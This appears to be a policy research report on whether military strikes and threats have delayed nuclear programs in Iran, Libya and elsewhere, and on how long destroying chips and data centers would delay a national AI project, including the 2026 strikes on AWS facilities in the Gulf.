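Iran's experience challenges the case for *nuclear latency*, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one. Iran had more of this ability than any state attacked before it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that it failed to deter major attacks, and that as Iran's nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, its security declined. This is a correlation in one country over two years, during a regional war that began for other reasons. Iran's leaders might conclude either that enrichment is not worth the danger or that they should have gone on to build a bomb.

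The attackers' goal was also less clear in the second war, because the governments combined two ideas that the Stimson Center separates. The first is that destroying facilities in time can delay a bomb. The second is that the main problem is who governs the country, so the regime has to change. The earlier cases give some support to the second idea, since Germany's and Syria's nuclear ambitions did not outlive their governments. But regime change takes far more than an air strike, and Iran's government survived even the killing of its supreme leader.

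Most analysts writing since then doubt that air power can end an advanced program. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that even a full-scale air war cannot end one without ground troops. War on the Rocks predicts that Iran will adapt by concealing and dispersing its program and gradually rebuilding it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* accepts that the strikes delayed the program, but says that the two campaigns "degraded monitoring without eliminating the program". It recommends a long covert campaign to make rebuilding unattractive. Iran's record before 2025 gives reason to doubt that this would work, because its program grew despite more than a decade of sabotage.

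Older research on delay mostly measured how attacks affected the target country, while some newer research examines their effect on other countries. RAND suggests that the strikes on Iran may discourage other would-be proliferators. In *The Nonproliferation Chilling Effect U.S. Strikes on Iran Nuclear Sites Could Cause*, Dumbacher fears that countries without nuclear weapons may decide that openness now carries more risk than reward. Both could be right about different countries. There is little evidence for either effect yet, and governments that decide to be less open are unlikely to say so.

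## Has the threat of attack restrained a nuclear program?

Threats of attack have probably restrained a nuclear program at least twice, both times in Iran, but no known threat has ended a program by itself. Iran stopped its organized weapons work in 2003, soon after the United States invaded neighboring Iraq. After September 2012, Iran kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20% below a limit Israel had named. Libya gave up its program in December 2003, after sanctions, threats and considerable reassurance. A government has little reason to comply with a threat unless it expects compliance to keep it safe, and what has happened to Libya and Iran since makes that harder to believe.

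Successful threats are hard to find, because a ruler who never starts a program for fear of attack leaves little evidence. The visible record isn't encouraging. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) counts at least 21 occasions when states threatened sanctions or force to stop nuclear proliferation. He also cites estimates that American threats of all kinds have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time.

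### Which threats are believable

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a threat of preventive war is believable if the attacker expects to lose less from the war than from its rival getting the bomb. A weak rival then has little reason to start a program that the attacker would notice. But a government that thinks it can hide a program may start one anyway, and an attacker that can't tell whether a program exists may go to war over one that doesn't, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

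Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe add that a rival has little reason to go to war until a program seems close to success. If so, threats are least believable against young programs, the ones Kreps and Fuhrmann found attacks could delay. Rachel Whitlark gives more weight to individual leaders' existing beliefs about nuclear weapons. Her view fits the American debate over China, where Kennedy found a Chinese bomb "intolerable" and Johnson, facing the same program a year later, let the test go ahead.

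### Iran in 2003

Around 2000, Iran's leaders approved about $100 million to build five warheads and planned to test a device by 2003. In autumn 2003, they secretly dissolved the organization doing the work and stopped building a tunnel complex meant for casting bomb cores. They also publicly suspended enrichment.

The American invasion of Iraq is the obvious explanation for Iran's concessions. American forces had beaten the Iraqi army in three weeks, in a war justified by weapons programs that Iraq didn't have, and Iran did have a weapons program. Pauly accepts that fear of an invasion produced the concessions. His acceptance carries some weight because the case counts against his own theory that threats need reassurance to work. Washington was offering Iran no reassurance.

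But Iran had other reasons to stop. In August 2002 satellite images had exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA had given Iran until the end of October 2003 to cooperate fully. If Iran refused, the agency could refer it to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. KPBS (2007) reported that American intelligence dated the halt to the start of international inspections that autumn. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* quotes a passage in which the agencies attributed the halt "primarily" to "international pressure", a phrase that could mean either inspectors or troops. The invasion had also removed Saddam, whose attack on Iran in 1980 had revived Iran's interest in a bomb. Iran probably would not have stopped so abruptly without the threat of war, but the threat might have achieved much less if nobody had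 discovered Natanz.

Iran also gave up less than it seemed to. It moved some of the research into universities and other places where it could claim a civilian purpose, and computer modeling of a nuclear explosion continued until 2009. It had no fissile material for a bomb in 2003, so pausing work on the rest of the weapon caused little delay.

Iran's restraint on enrichment faded along with the threat of attack. By 2005 American troops were fighting an insurgency in Iraq, and that August Iran began converting uranium again. It resumed installing centrifuges in 2006 despite threats of sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*. Yet American intelligence judged, with moderate confidence, that the weapons program had not restarted by mid-2007. Either fear of attack had a longer effect on weapons work, which was the hardest part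 of the program to explain away, or Iran had decided that it could wait.

### The red line of September 2012

On September 27, 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he said, the Associated Press (2012) reported. The line stood for 250 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment, according to the Belfer Center's *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?* (2013). About a third of the gas's weight is fluorine. Netanyahu expected Iran to reach that amount by the next summer.

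Iran never openly crossed the line. Nearly a year later it had made 373 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% but had only 186 on hand, Iran Times reported. It was still enriching to that level as fast as before, but the stock had grown by only 4 kilograms in three months because Iran was turning most of the new material into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The reactor already had all the fuel it needed, so it is hard to see a civilian reason for making more.

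This is some of the best evidence that a threat can restrain a program, because Netanyahu had named a specific amount of uranium and inspectors regularly published how much Iran had. (A red line for AI would need something as easy to measure.) Even so, Israelis disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line. In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said it had, and Netanyahu said it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. Yadlin may have been counting the converted uranium, which Iran could have turned back into gas.

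The red line doesn't fully explain Iran's restraint. BICOM, a British organization that publishes research on Israel, noted that Iran was already converting some of the uranium by August 2012, when it had just over 90 kilograms. Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and it had begun secret talks with the United States in Oman in the summer of 2012. The threat explains why Iran stayed under a particular limit, but sanctions and diplomacy better explain why it agreed in November 2013 to eliminate the stock in return for limited sanctions relief.

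Israel also seems unlikely to have carried out the threat. Netanyahu and his defense minister, Ehud Barak, had wanted to strike for years, but the heads of the army and the intelligence services opposed them. The United States refused to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel lacked, and at one point it was sending a senior official to Israel every week, partly because Israel was unlikely to attack during a visit. Pauly finds that the Israeli debate had died down by mid-2012, before Netanyahu drew his line. Iran may not have known this, or it may have been more afraid of American bombers, since the United States was publicizing a bomb designed for targets like Fordow. Staying under the line also required little sacrifice, because Iran kept its centrifuges running and lost only what it could make again.

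### Libya in 2003

The threat of attack did not at first restrain Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya in response to a terrorist attack in Berlin, hitting one of his homes. He kept the nuclear program going, hid more of it, and said that the Arabs needed an atomic bomb to defend themselves.

By 2003 Libya was negotiating over its weapons, and Vice President Dick Cheney and others credited the invasion of Iraq. The dates only partly support them. Libya had tried without success to trade away its program in the early 1990s, and secret talks with the United States and Britain opened in May 1999. The 2003 weapons talks began in March, shortly before the invasion. By then, sanctions had been in place for years, and Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s.

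Qaddafi took the threat of attack seriously, but it also made him hold on to his program. Soon after the September 11 attacks, when American threats became much more believable, Libya paid A. Q. Khan's smuggling network at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. In mid-December 2003, when a deal with Libya was nearly complete, American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Qaddafi hesitated, afraid that he would be next even if he signed. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the phone reassuring him, and Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up its weapons programs.

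The military threat was probably one of several reasons Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program, and sanctions gave him a more lasting reason to settle. The program he gave up also barely worked. By 2002 Libya had one complete cascade of nine centrifuges and had not put uranium gas into any of them.

### Why compliance has to bring safety

Qaddafi's behavior makes sense if a threat includes a promise not to attack a target that complies. Fuhrmann quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on this point in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*: "One more step and I shoot" works only if it also means "And if you stop I won't."

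The reasoning fits in one line. Say that complying costs the target $C$, an attack would cost it $H$, and the chance of an attack is $p$ if it defies the threat and $q$ if it complies. It should comply when

$$C < (p - q)\,H.$$

Suppose that $H$ is 100 and $C$ is 20. If the chance of attack is 50% when the target defies and 10% when it complies, complying saves 40, which is more than $C$, so the target complies. Suppose the attacker then moves an army to the border and talks of overthrowing the government, and the chances rise to 80% and 70%. The target is more frightened, but complying now saves only 10, so it defies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the target doubt the promise that it will be spared if it complies.

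He gives several reasons why $q$ may be high. The government making the threat may have other grievances, one of its allies may attack anyway, or the target's confession may supply the case for war. The Americans and British dealt with all of these in Libya. They tied UN sanctions to the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and American sanctions to the weapons, so that Libya could settle one dispute at a time. They kept the talks secret from Israel and from hard-liners in Washington. When they seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003, they showed Qaddafi the evidence privately. He let inspectors in within two weeks.

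Pauly's ratings for Iran show how his theory does over a longer period. The threats include sanctions as well as force.

| Period | Credibility of the threat | Credibility of the assurance | Did Iran concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | High | Low | Partly |
| 2006 | Medium | Low | No |
| 2009–11 | Medium | Low | No |
| 2012–15 | High | High | Yes |
| 2017–18 | High | Low | No |
| After 2018 | High | Lower | No |

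Pauly made these ratings knowing how each episode ended, and relied partly on interviews with American officials defending their own work. The best evidence is the comparison between the last row and the 2015 deal. Iran made concessions in that deal when its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. In 2018 President Trump left the deal and reimposed sanctions, although his own administration had certified that Iran was complying. By 2020 exports were below half a million barrels a day, and Iran responded by enriching more. Its defiance can't have been due to a lack of economic pressure, though it may have been partly due to Washington demanding much more than before.

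### When the threat comes from an ally

South Korea and Taiwan gave in to pressure from the United States, which protected them both, rather than to a threat of attack. Washington pushed South Korea into dropping a reprocessing plant in the 1970s and Taiwan into shutting down a reactor in 1988. Similarly, in 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the possibility of cutting off aid to Iran if it acquired reprocessing plants, while also reassuring the shah of American support, and the shah dropped the idea.

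An ally that threatens to withdraw its protection avoids most of the assurance problem, because it can promise to continue that protection if the target complies. An enemy can promise only not to attack. These cases are therefore weak evidence on whether threats of force work, and counting them as successes for coercion would make bombing threats look more effective than they are.

### Attacks in the middle of talks

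Few attacks have come with more warning than the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Maloney points out in *What Comes After the 12-Day War* that five American presidents had pledged to keep Iran from the threshold of a nuclear weapon, yet the first Israeli strike still shocked Tehran. Iran may have been surprised partly because it was negotiating with Washington at the time. The attack of February 2026 came two days after another round of talks.

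The strikes showed that negotiating gives no protection, but they did not punish Iran for complying, since Iran had accepted no new limits and was still enriching uranium to 60% when the first bombs fell. Iran had also, as far as anyone knows, stopped short of building a bomb, and if it thought this would keep it safe, it was mistaken. The National Interest's *After Prevention* (2011) predicted that after a preventive strike Iran might stop believing any American promise of restraint. Iran's insistence on a permanent end to the war before inspectors return is consistent with that prediction, but a government that only wanted to hide its uranium would insist on the same thing.

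The way the second war was fought added to the problem. In *The ambiguity spiral in Iran*, Lin-Greenberg (2026) argues that Trump's changing account of the war's purpose has made a truce harder to reach. A government that doesn't know what its enemy wants can't tell how to comply. Small Wars Journal adds that the strikes weakened the command structures Iran would need to negotiate and enforce a bargain.

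Libya is the starker example because it had kept its side of the 2003 nuclear deal. In 2006 Britain signed a letter promising not to use force against it. In 2011 Britain and the United States joined the war that overthrew Qaddafi, who was killed that October. They intervened because they feared that he was about to massacre his opponents. By the accounts Pauly collected, President Obama's senior advisers hardly discussed the deal, though a few younger staff members warned that countries like Iran might conclude they needed a bomb. Nobody had planned to disarm Qaddafi and then attack him, but that does little to reassure the next ruler offered such a deal. Still, Iran signed its own deal in 2015, so Libya's fate did not make agreement impossible.

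### Can the ability to build a bomb deter an attack?

A state that doubts such promises may look for safety in nuclear latency. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways latency could deter an attack. The attacker may fear provoking the target into building a bomb, fear nuclear retaliation later in the war, or be unsure whether the target already has a bomb.

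All of these are weaker than a finished weapon, because the reply is months away and the attacker can use that time to bomb the plants. Latency also creates an assurance problem, because the state that has it must convince a rival that it will build a bomb if attacked and won't if left alone. Each step toward a bomb makes the first claim more believable and the second less so. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, each step also brings the program closer to the point where an attack becomes worthwhile.

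In earlier years, Israeli and American officials worried that bombing Iran would drive its program underground, and fear of pushing Iran to build a bomb may have helped prevent an attack. But *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* found that Iran's capacity to build a bomb did not deter the attacks of June 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, Iran has still not built one in response, which will make it less frightening when the next country warns that an attack would push it to build a bomb.

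## How long would destroying its hardware delay an AI project?

If an attacker destroyed nine-tenths of a country's AI chips while the world's factories kept making new ones, the country could replace them in about eight months. If chip output also fell by nine-tenths, replacing them would take about two and a half years. These figures come from simple arithmetic, and a more detailed model from 2026 gives a similar range. No attack has tested these estimates. The nearest case is Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026. The damaged sites recovered very slowly, but most of their work soon moved elsewhere.

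### Which parts would survive?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy the idea of controlling a scarce input. For AI that input is usually chips. When judging an attack, it is better to compare chips with centrifuges than with fissile material, because a program runs chips and centrifuges in large numbers to make something else, and what they make can outlast them.

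| Part of an AI project | Nearest nuclear counterpart | How the owner replaces it | After an attack on the main data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Centrifuges and their halls | As fast as factories and builders can deliver | Mostly lost |
| Power supply | The same | Repairs, generators or another site | Probably interrupted |
| Chip factories | Workshops that assemble centrifuges | Over years | Untouched, and often in another country |
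| Model weights | Enriched uranium | By copying a file | Survive if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Algorithms | Weapon designs | From documents and memory | Survive |
| Staff | Nuclear scientists | Through years of training | Mostly survive |

A power cut would do less lasting damage to a data center than to a centrifuge plant. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Cutting that supply would stop the work, but chips, unlike the centrifuges at Natanz in 2021, have no spinning rotors for a power cut to damage. A training run could resume from its last saved copy once the power came back.

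Chip factories are the scarcest part of the supply chain, and they determine how quickly a project can replace destroyed hardware, just as the assembly building that exploded at Natanz in 2020 determined how quickly Iran could replace centrifuges. A shortage at one stage of production can delay the rest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a finished chip. Making more processors would not have helped much. The leading factories also supply many countries, so an attack on them would hurt neutral countries and probably the attacker too.

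A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI project to save. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. A copy kept at another site would survive a bombing without the deep tunnel that Iran's enriched uranium needs. But a developer worried about theft may keep very few copies, which makes the model easier to destroy.

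Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so an attack on hardware can delay the development of a new model but does much less to stop the use of an existing one. Similarly, attacking Iran's centrifuges could do much less about uranium it had already enriched to 60%. But an owner short of chips would still have trouble running enough copies of a model to do much research or military work.

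*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some algorithmic advances don't depend on large clusters of chips in particular places, so it is hard to see how sabotaging those clusters would stop them. Staff are harder to replace than algorithms, but several rival American companies train comparable models, so the necessary skills are probably less concentrated than they were in Iran's weapons research.

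### How fast would the chips come back?

Let a country's stock of computing power be 1 on the day of the attack, and suppose that it would otherwise multiply by $g$ every year. After $t$ years it would be $g^t$, so factories would have added $g^t - 1$. If a share $s$ of the stock survives and output continues at a fraction $f$ of what was planned, the stock after the attack is

$$C(t) = s + f\,(g^t - 1).$$

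It returns to its old level when $C(t) = 1$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1 + \frac{1-s}{f}\right)}{\ln g}.$$

Suppose a project's stock of hardware triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If hardware output continues as planned, the stock returns to its old level after $\ln 1.9 / \ln 3$ years, or about 7 months. If output also falls to a tenth of the planned level, recovery takes $\ln 10 / \ln 3$ years, or about 2.1 years.

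The world's stock of AI compute did roughly triple in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but growth now looks a little slower. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will too, and the two recovery times lengthen to about 8 months and 2.5 years.

Growth was roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If growth fell to a doubling each year, recovery would take 11 months if chip output were intact and 3.3 years if it were not. Destroying chips matters less in a fast-growing industry because most of the chips are new. When the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, 84% of it is less than two years old.

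A project that has returned to its old level is still behind, because it would have kept growing without the attack. The next table shows how late it reaches various levels, assuming it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Level the project would have reached | 90% of chips destroyed, output intact | Chips intact, output cut by 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the attack | 8 months late | No delay | 2.5 years late |
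| One year later | 4 months late | 2 years late | 2.5 years late |
| Two years later | 2 months late | 2.3 years late | 2.5 years late |
| Three years later | 3 weeks late | 2.4 years late | 2.5 years late |

Destroying existing chips matters less over time because later production far exceeds the loss. Cutting chip production has no effect at first, but then causes a delay that lasts as long as the cut does. So an attacker who wants to stop a project that is about to succeed has to destroy chips, while one worried about a project several years away would gain far more from cutting the supply. The stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, whereas nuclear programs, such as Iraq's in 1981, had no such growth to make up for a raid.

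When two countries are competing, which one is ahead may matter more than how long either is delayed. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the United States lost nine-tenths of its share, it would have 7.2% of the original total left, less than China. But if new chips kept going to both countries in the same proportions as before, the United States would be ahead again in under three weeks. China could keep its lead for long only if the supply of new chips to the United States fell much more than the supply to China.

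All these figures assume that there are data centers to house the new chips. Many of the chips would go into data centers that were already under construction, and sites grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The figures also assume that somebody keeps paying for the rebuilding. A company might stop building in a country under attack, and its insurers might require it to stop, unless the government took over the cost.

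### A 2026 model of strikes on the United States and China

A more detailed quantitative model from 2026 puts the delay at roughly one to five years. It covers only the physical destruction of AI hardware. It starts with the "effective compute" a country would need to reach some milestone, such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or a superintelligence. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so a country can increase it with better chips, more chips or better algorithms.

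The model then compares two timelines, one with an attack and one without. Its forecast of global compute comes from Romeo Dean and is apparently the one in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which expected the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year through 2027. The model uses data from Epoch AI to divide this compute among countries and sites. China has 9% of it at the time of the attack, assuming the United States has by then restricted chip smuggling and remote access to chips. For software, the model uses work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, in which more compute also leads to better algorithms.

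| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Between 50% and 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, other version | The chip supply chain | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect close to the milestone |
| Medium | Both at once | Peak delay only somewhat longer, but it holds up much better later on |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

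The first two rows match the arithmetic above. New chips soon make up for the ones destroyed, and a cut in supply is useful only if the target still needs chips that haven't been made yet. The formula also gives roughly the upper end of the range. If output falls to a tenth and the attacker destroys nine-tenths of what is left, only a hundredth of the planned chips remain, and returning to the old level takes about five years.

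Late attacks delay a project less than early ones. An attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of no more than three years in any of the scenarios. This is a problem for deterrence, because governments would have the best evidence of danger when a strike would gain them the least. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that early attacks also worked better against nuclear programs.

The target can also recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government can give the leading company 90% of these chips and of all later production. The company then stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

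Suppose that a project uses 9% of its country's AI chips, and an attack destroys 90% of the country's chips. If the government then gives the project nine-tenths of the surviving chips, the project again has 9% of the original stock, so it has lost nothing. If it had been using 30% of the chips before the attack, the same reallocation would leave it with less than a third of what it had.

Pooling would be fairly easy to organize now. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading AI developers still use less than half of it. This protection may not last, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year by the same group's estimate, faster than the world's total. As the leading project uses a larger share of the national stock, the government has less to take from others to replace the project's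 losses.

The model has a serious political gap, which its author acknowledges. It assumes the target keeps building at the planned rate throughout the attacks, whatever this costs. Attacks would probably frighten off private investors, and a government that replaced their money would be deliberately choosing to race, as Saddam did after the Osirak raid. If it decided not to race, as Germany did over heavy water, the delay could be much longer than five years.

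The range also covers only attacks that somebody could carry out. Causing a delay of several years would mean destroying hardware at dozens of sites at once, which the author thinks is nearly impossible for China to do to the United States. China would need to reach more sites from farther away, and it depends on some of the same imported chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also doubts that sabotage can deny a rival progress. Both objections are stronger against bombing than against the covert methods that Hendrycks and his co-authors would try first. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of how those methods would affect an AI project.

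### How much depends on software?

The model's three-year limit depends on its assumption that algorithms improve very quickly once AI systems do much of the research. A simpler calculation can show how much this assumption matters.

Suppose an attack leaves a tenth of the chips and a tenth of the planned output, so that the stock of chips runs 2.5 years behind schedule. Two and a half years after any given date, the project has the chips it would have had on that date without the attack. Its software is at least as good, because the attack did not erase what the staff already knew. So the project is at most 2.5 years late, however fast or slow software progress is, and better software can shorten the delay.

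How much shorter the delay gets depends on how fast algorithms were improving and how badly the loss of chips slows research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but nobody knows how strongly their progress depends on them. For a range of possibilities, the table shows how late the project reaches the level of effective compute it would otherwise have had one year after the attack.

| How research speed depends on chips | Software triples in efficiency each year | Effective compute grows a millionfold in a year |
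|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 14 months late | 2 months late |
| With the square root (a tenth of the chips gives a third of the speed) | 23 months late | 17 months late |
| In proportion (a tenth of the chips gives a tenth of the speed) | 27 months late | 25 months late |

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives the millionfold gain in the last column as its author's median guess for the first year after AI systems fully automate research at an AI company going as fast as it can. The figure is speculative, and the true one could easily be a hundred times smaller.

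The speed of software progress matters most in the top row, where very fast progress reduces the delay from over a year to two months, and hardly matters in the bottom row. In the 2026 model, compute drives algorithmic progress with diminishing returns, which puts it somewhere between these cases. The exact number of months therefore depends on a rapid takeoff, but the model's broad conclusion does not. The delay would still be a few years at most, as long as some chips keep arriving.

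Automation also changes which row of the table applies. Human researchers survive an attack on a data center and can keep thinking with few chips, but AI researchers run on the chips, so losing nine-tenths of the chips means losing most of the research staff. A highly automated project would have the fastest software progress but would also suffer most from losing hardware. The table suggests a delay of about two years for such a project, though pooling would shorten it.

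### The attacks on data centers in 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical weapons against the public cloud.

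According to AWS, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers that are supposed to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so backup plans designed for a fire or power failure in one zone failed.

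Many of the customers recovered quickly. Within days, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and others were running again, though the app of a large Abu Dhabi bank was still down. Services recovered by moving to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its own website the same way, and its staff restored missing data by hand from their local systems.

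AWS had still not restored the damaged data centers by mid-September. In April a further disruption knocked out a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that at the end of that month AWS warned of several more months of disruption and was still not billing customers there. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS concluded on September 15 that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

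AWS had begun advising customers to move in March, after the first damage in Bahrain, and most did so before the region failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The customers who lost data permanently had neither moved nor kept a copy elsewhere. Copying would likewise protect model weights only if the owner did it before the attack.

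The attacks are mixed evidence about AI projects. They suggest that a damaged data center can stay out of use for longer than the eight months in the worked example, at least while a war continues around it. But the eight-month figure applies to a country's total computing power, and AWS used spare capacity abroad to replace what its customers had lost. The loss was also small for a company of its size. Amazon had committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026 alone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

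A leading AI project would be harder to move than a bank's app, which needs only a tiny share of another site's capacity. A large training run may need more chips than any other site has free. In that case, the project's owner would have to take chips from customers or other companies, which is the pooling that the 2026 model describes.

RUSI considers it highly likely that the UAE strikes were deliberate and suggests that Iran wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies, disrupt daily life, and perhaps affect military users of the cloud. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to find out what role the sites played in supporting enemy forces. Iran probably wasn't trying to delay anyone's AI research. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether any military work was running at the sites, since cloud companies don't publish which sites their customers use and can shift work between them.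 An attacker trying to stop a particular AI project would face the same problem.

RUSI notes that the United States and Israel also hacked and physically attacked Iran's own digital infrastructure, reportedly including a data center in Tehran. A country under sanctions is less able than an AWS customer to move its work abroad. In that respect the Tehran strike may be closer to an attack on a national AI project, but without figures for the damage and the outage, it provides no estimate of how long recovery would take.

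Operators responded mainly by spreading out. RUSI points out that the strikes weaken the argument for keeping a country's data at home, since the customers who recovered fastest were those who could move elsewhere. It adds that most governments don't know which of their essential services depend on which data centers, so they can't easily decide what to protect. The UAE has begun to revise its plans for a major AI data center project. A Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel says the country is considering dispersed sites, underground halls and blast-resistant construction.

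Iraq took these measures after 1981, and Iran did after 2020. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends the opposite, that rivals leave their data centers exposed. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. A government that splits its chips among many small sites may also slow its own project somewhat, even if nobody ever attacks it. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

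## Would states attack a rival's AI project, judging by the nuclear cases?

Judging by the nuclear cases, the United States and China would probably sabotage each other's AI projects in secret but would be unlikely to bomb them. The United States reportedly tried to hack North Korea's nuclear program after North Korea had the bomb, but none of the main air raids hit a nuclear-armed country. People who expect AI to be different argue that leaders will see far more at stake, a claim that the nuclear cases can only partly test.

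### Who attacked whom

States have bombed the nuclear programs of Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation doesn't fully explain why the United States didn't attack the programs of China and North Korea. China had no bomb when President Johnson decided against an attack in September 1964, and North Korea had at most one or two in 1994. Washington held back largely because either country could have started a large conventional war. Attacking an AI project in the United States, China or Russia would be riskier still, because all three also have nuclear missiles.

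Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the steps China might take to stop an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), from mildest to most extreme. The table compares these steps with the nuclear cases.

| Possible attack | Closest nuclear precedent | Against a nuclear-armed country? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers | Stuxnet | Reportedly tried on North Korea around 2010 |
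| Sabotage by unknown hands | Explosions at La Seyne (1979) and Natanz (2020) | None among the main cases |
| Frequent killings of leading researchers | Killings of Iranian scientists | None among the main cases |
| Conventional missile strikes | Osirak, al-Kibar, Iran's enrichment plants | Considered against China (1969) and North Korea (2017–18) |
| Tactical nuclear strikes | None; American officers listed the option for China in 1963 | None |
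| Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, to burn out electronics | None | None |

Only the first row has a precedent against a nuclear-armed country, the US cyberattack on North Korea. That attack reportedly failed because the worm couldn't get in, not because the US feared North Korea's response. AI companies should be easier to get into than North Korea because they have many outside connections.

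### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025) make the most systematic attempt to judge the odds of such an attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They conclude that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, is unlikely in absolute terms to tempt states into war. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables behind that judgment in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

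The risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to shift power sharply through explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is fast and the first country to get there stays ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Two nuclear cases fit this pattern. Israel raided Iraq's Osirak reactor when Begin feared for Israel's existence, and the United States held back from attacking China's program after Robert Johnson's State Department study found that a Chinese bomb would change little. The Soviet case fits badly, because Washington rejected preventive war even though losing its nuclear monopoly to its main enemy was a very large shift in power. No nuclear case shows what leaders do when they expect a first-mover advantage to last, since the American monopoly ended after four years.

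**Whether an attack would work.** Robert Johnson expected a raid on China to delay its nuclear program by four or five years at best, which weakened the case for it. But states don't always attack when they expect to succeed. In 1994 American planners were sure they could destroy Yongbyon, and Perry still advised against it. Estimates that bombing would delay an AI project by a few years assume strikes on dozens of sites, so a government would have reason to doubt that its plan would work.

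**Harm from retaliation.** North Korea's artillery is the clearest evidence that the prospect of retaliation deters attacks. The war of February 2026 is partial evidence against this, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran even though it could close the Strait of Hormuz, which it then did. They may have underestimated the harm from a closure, which was in any case far less than a nuclear war would cause.

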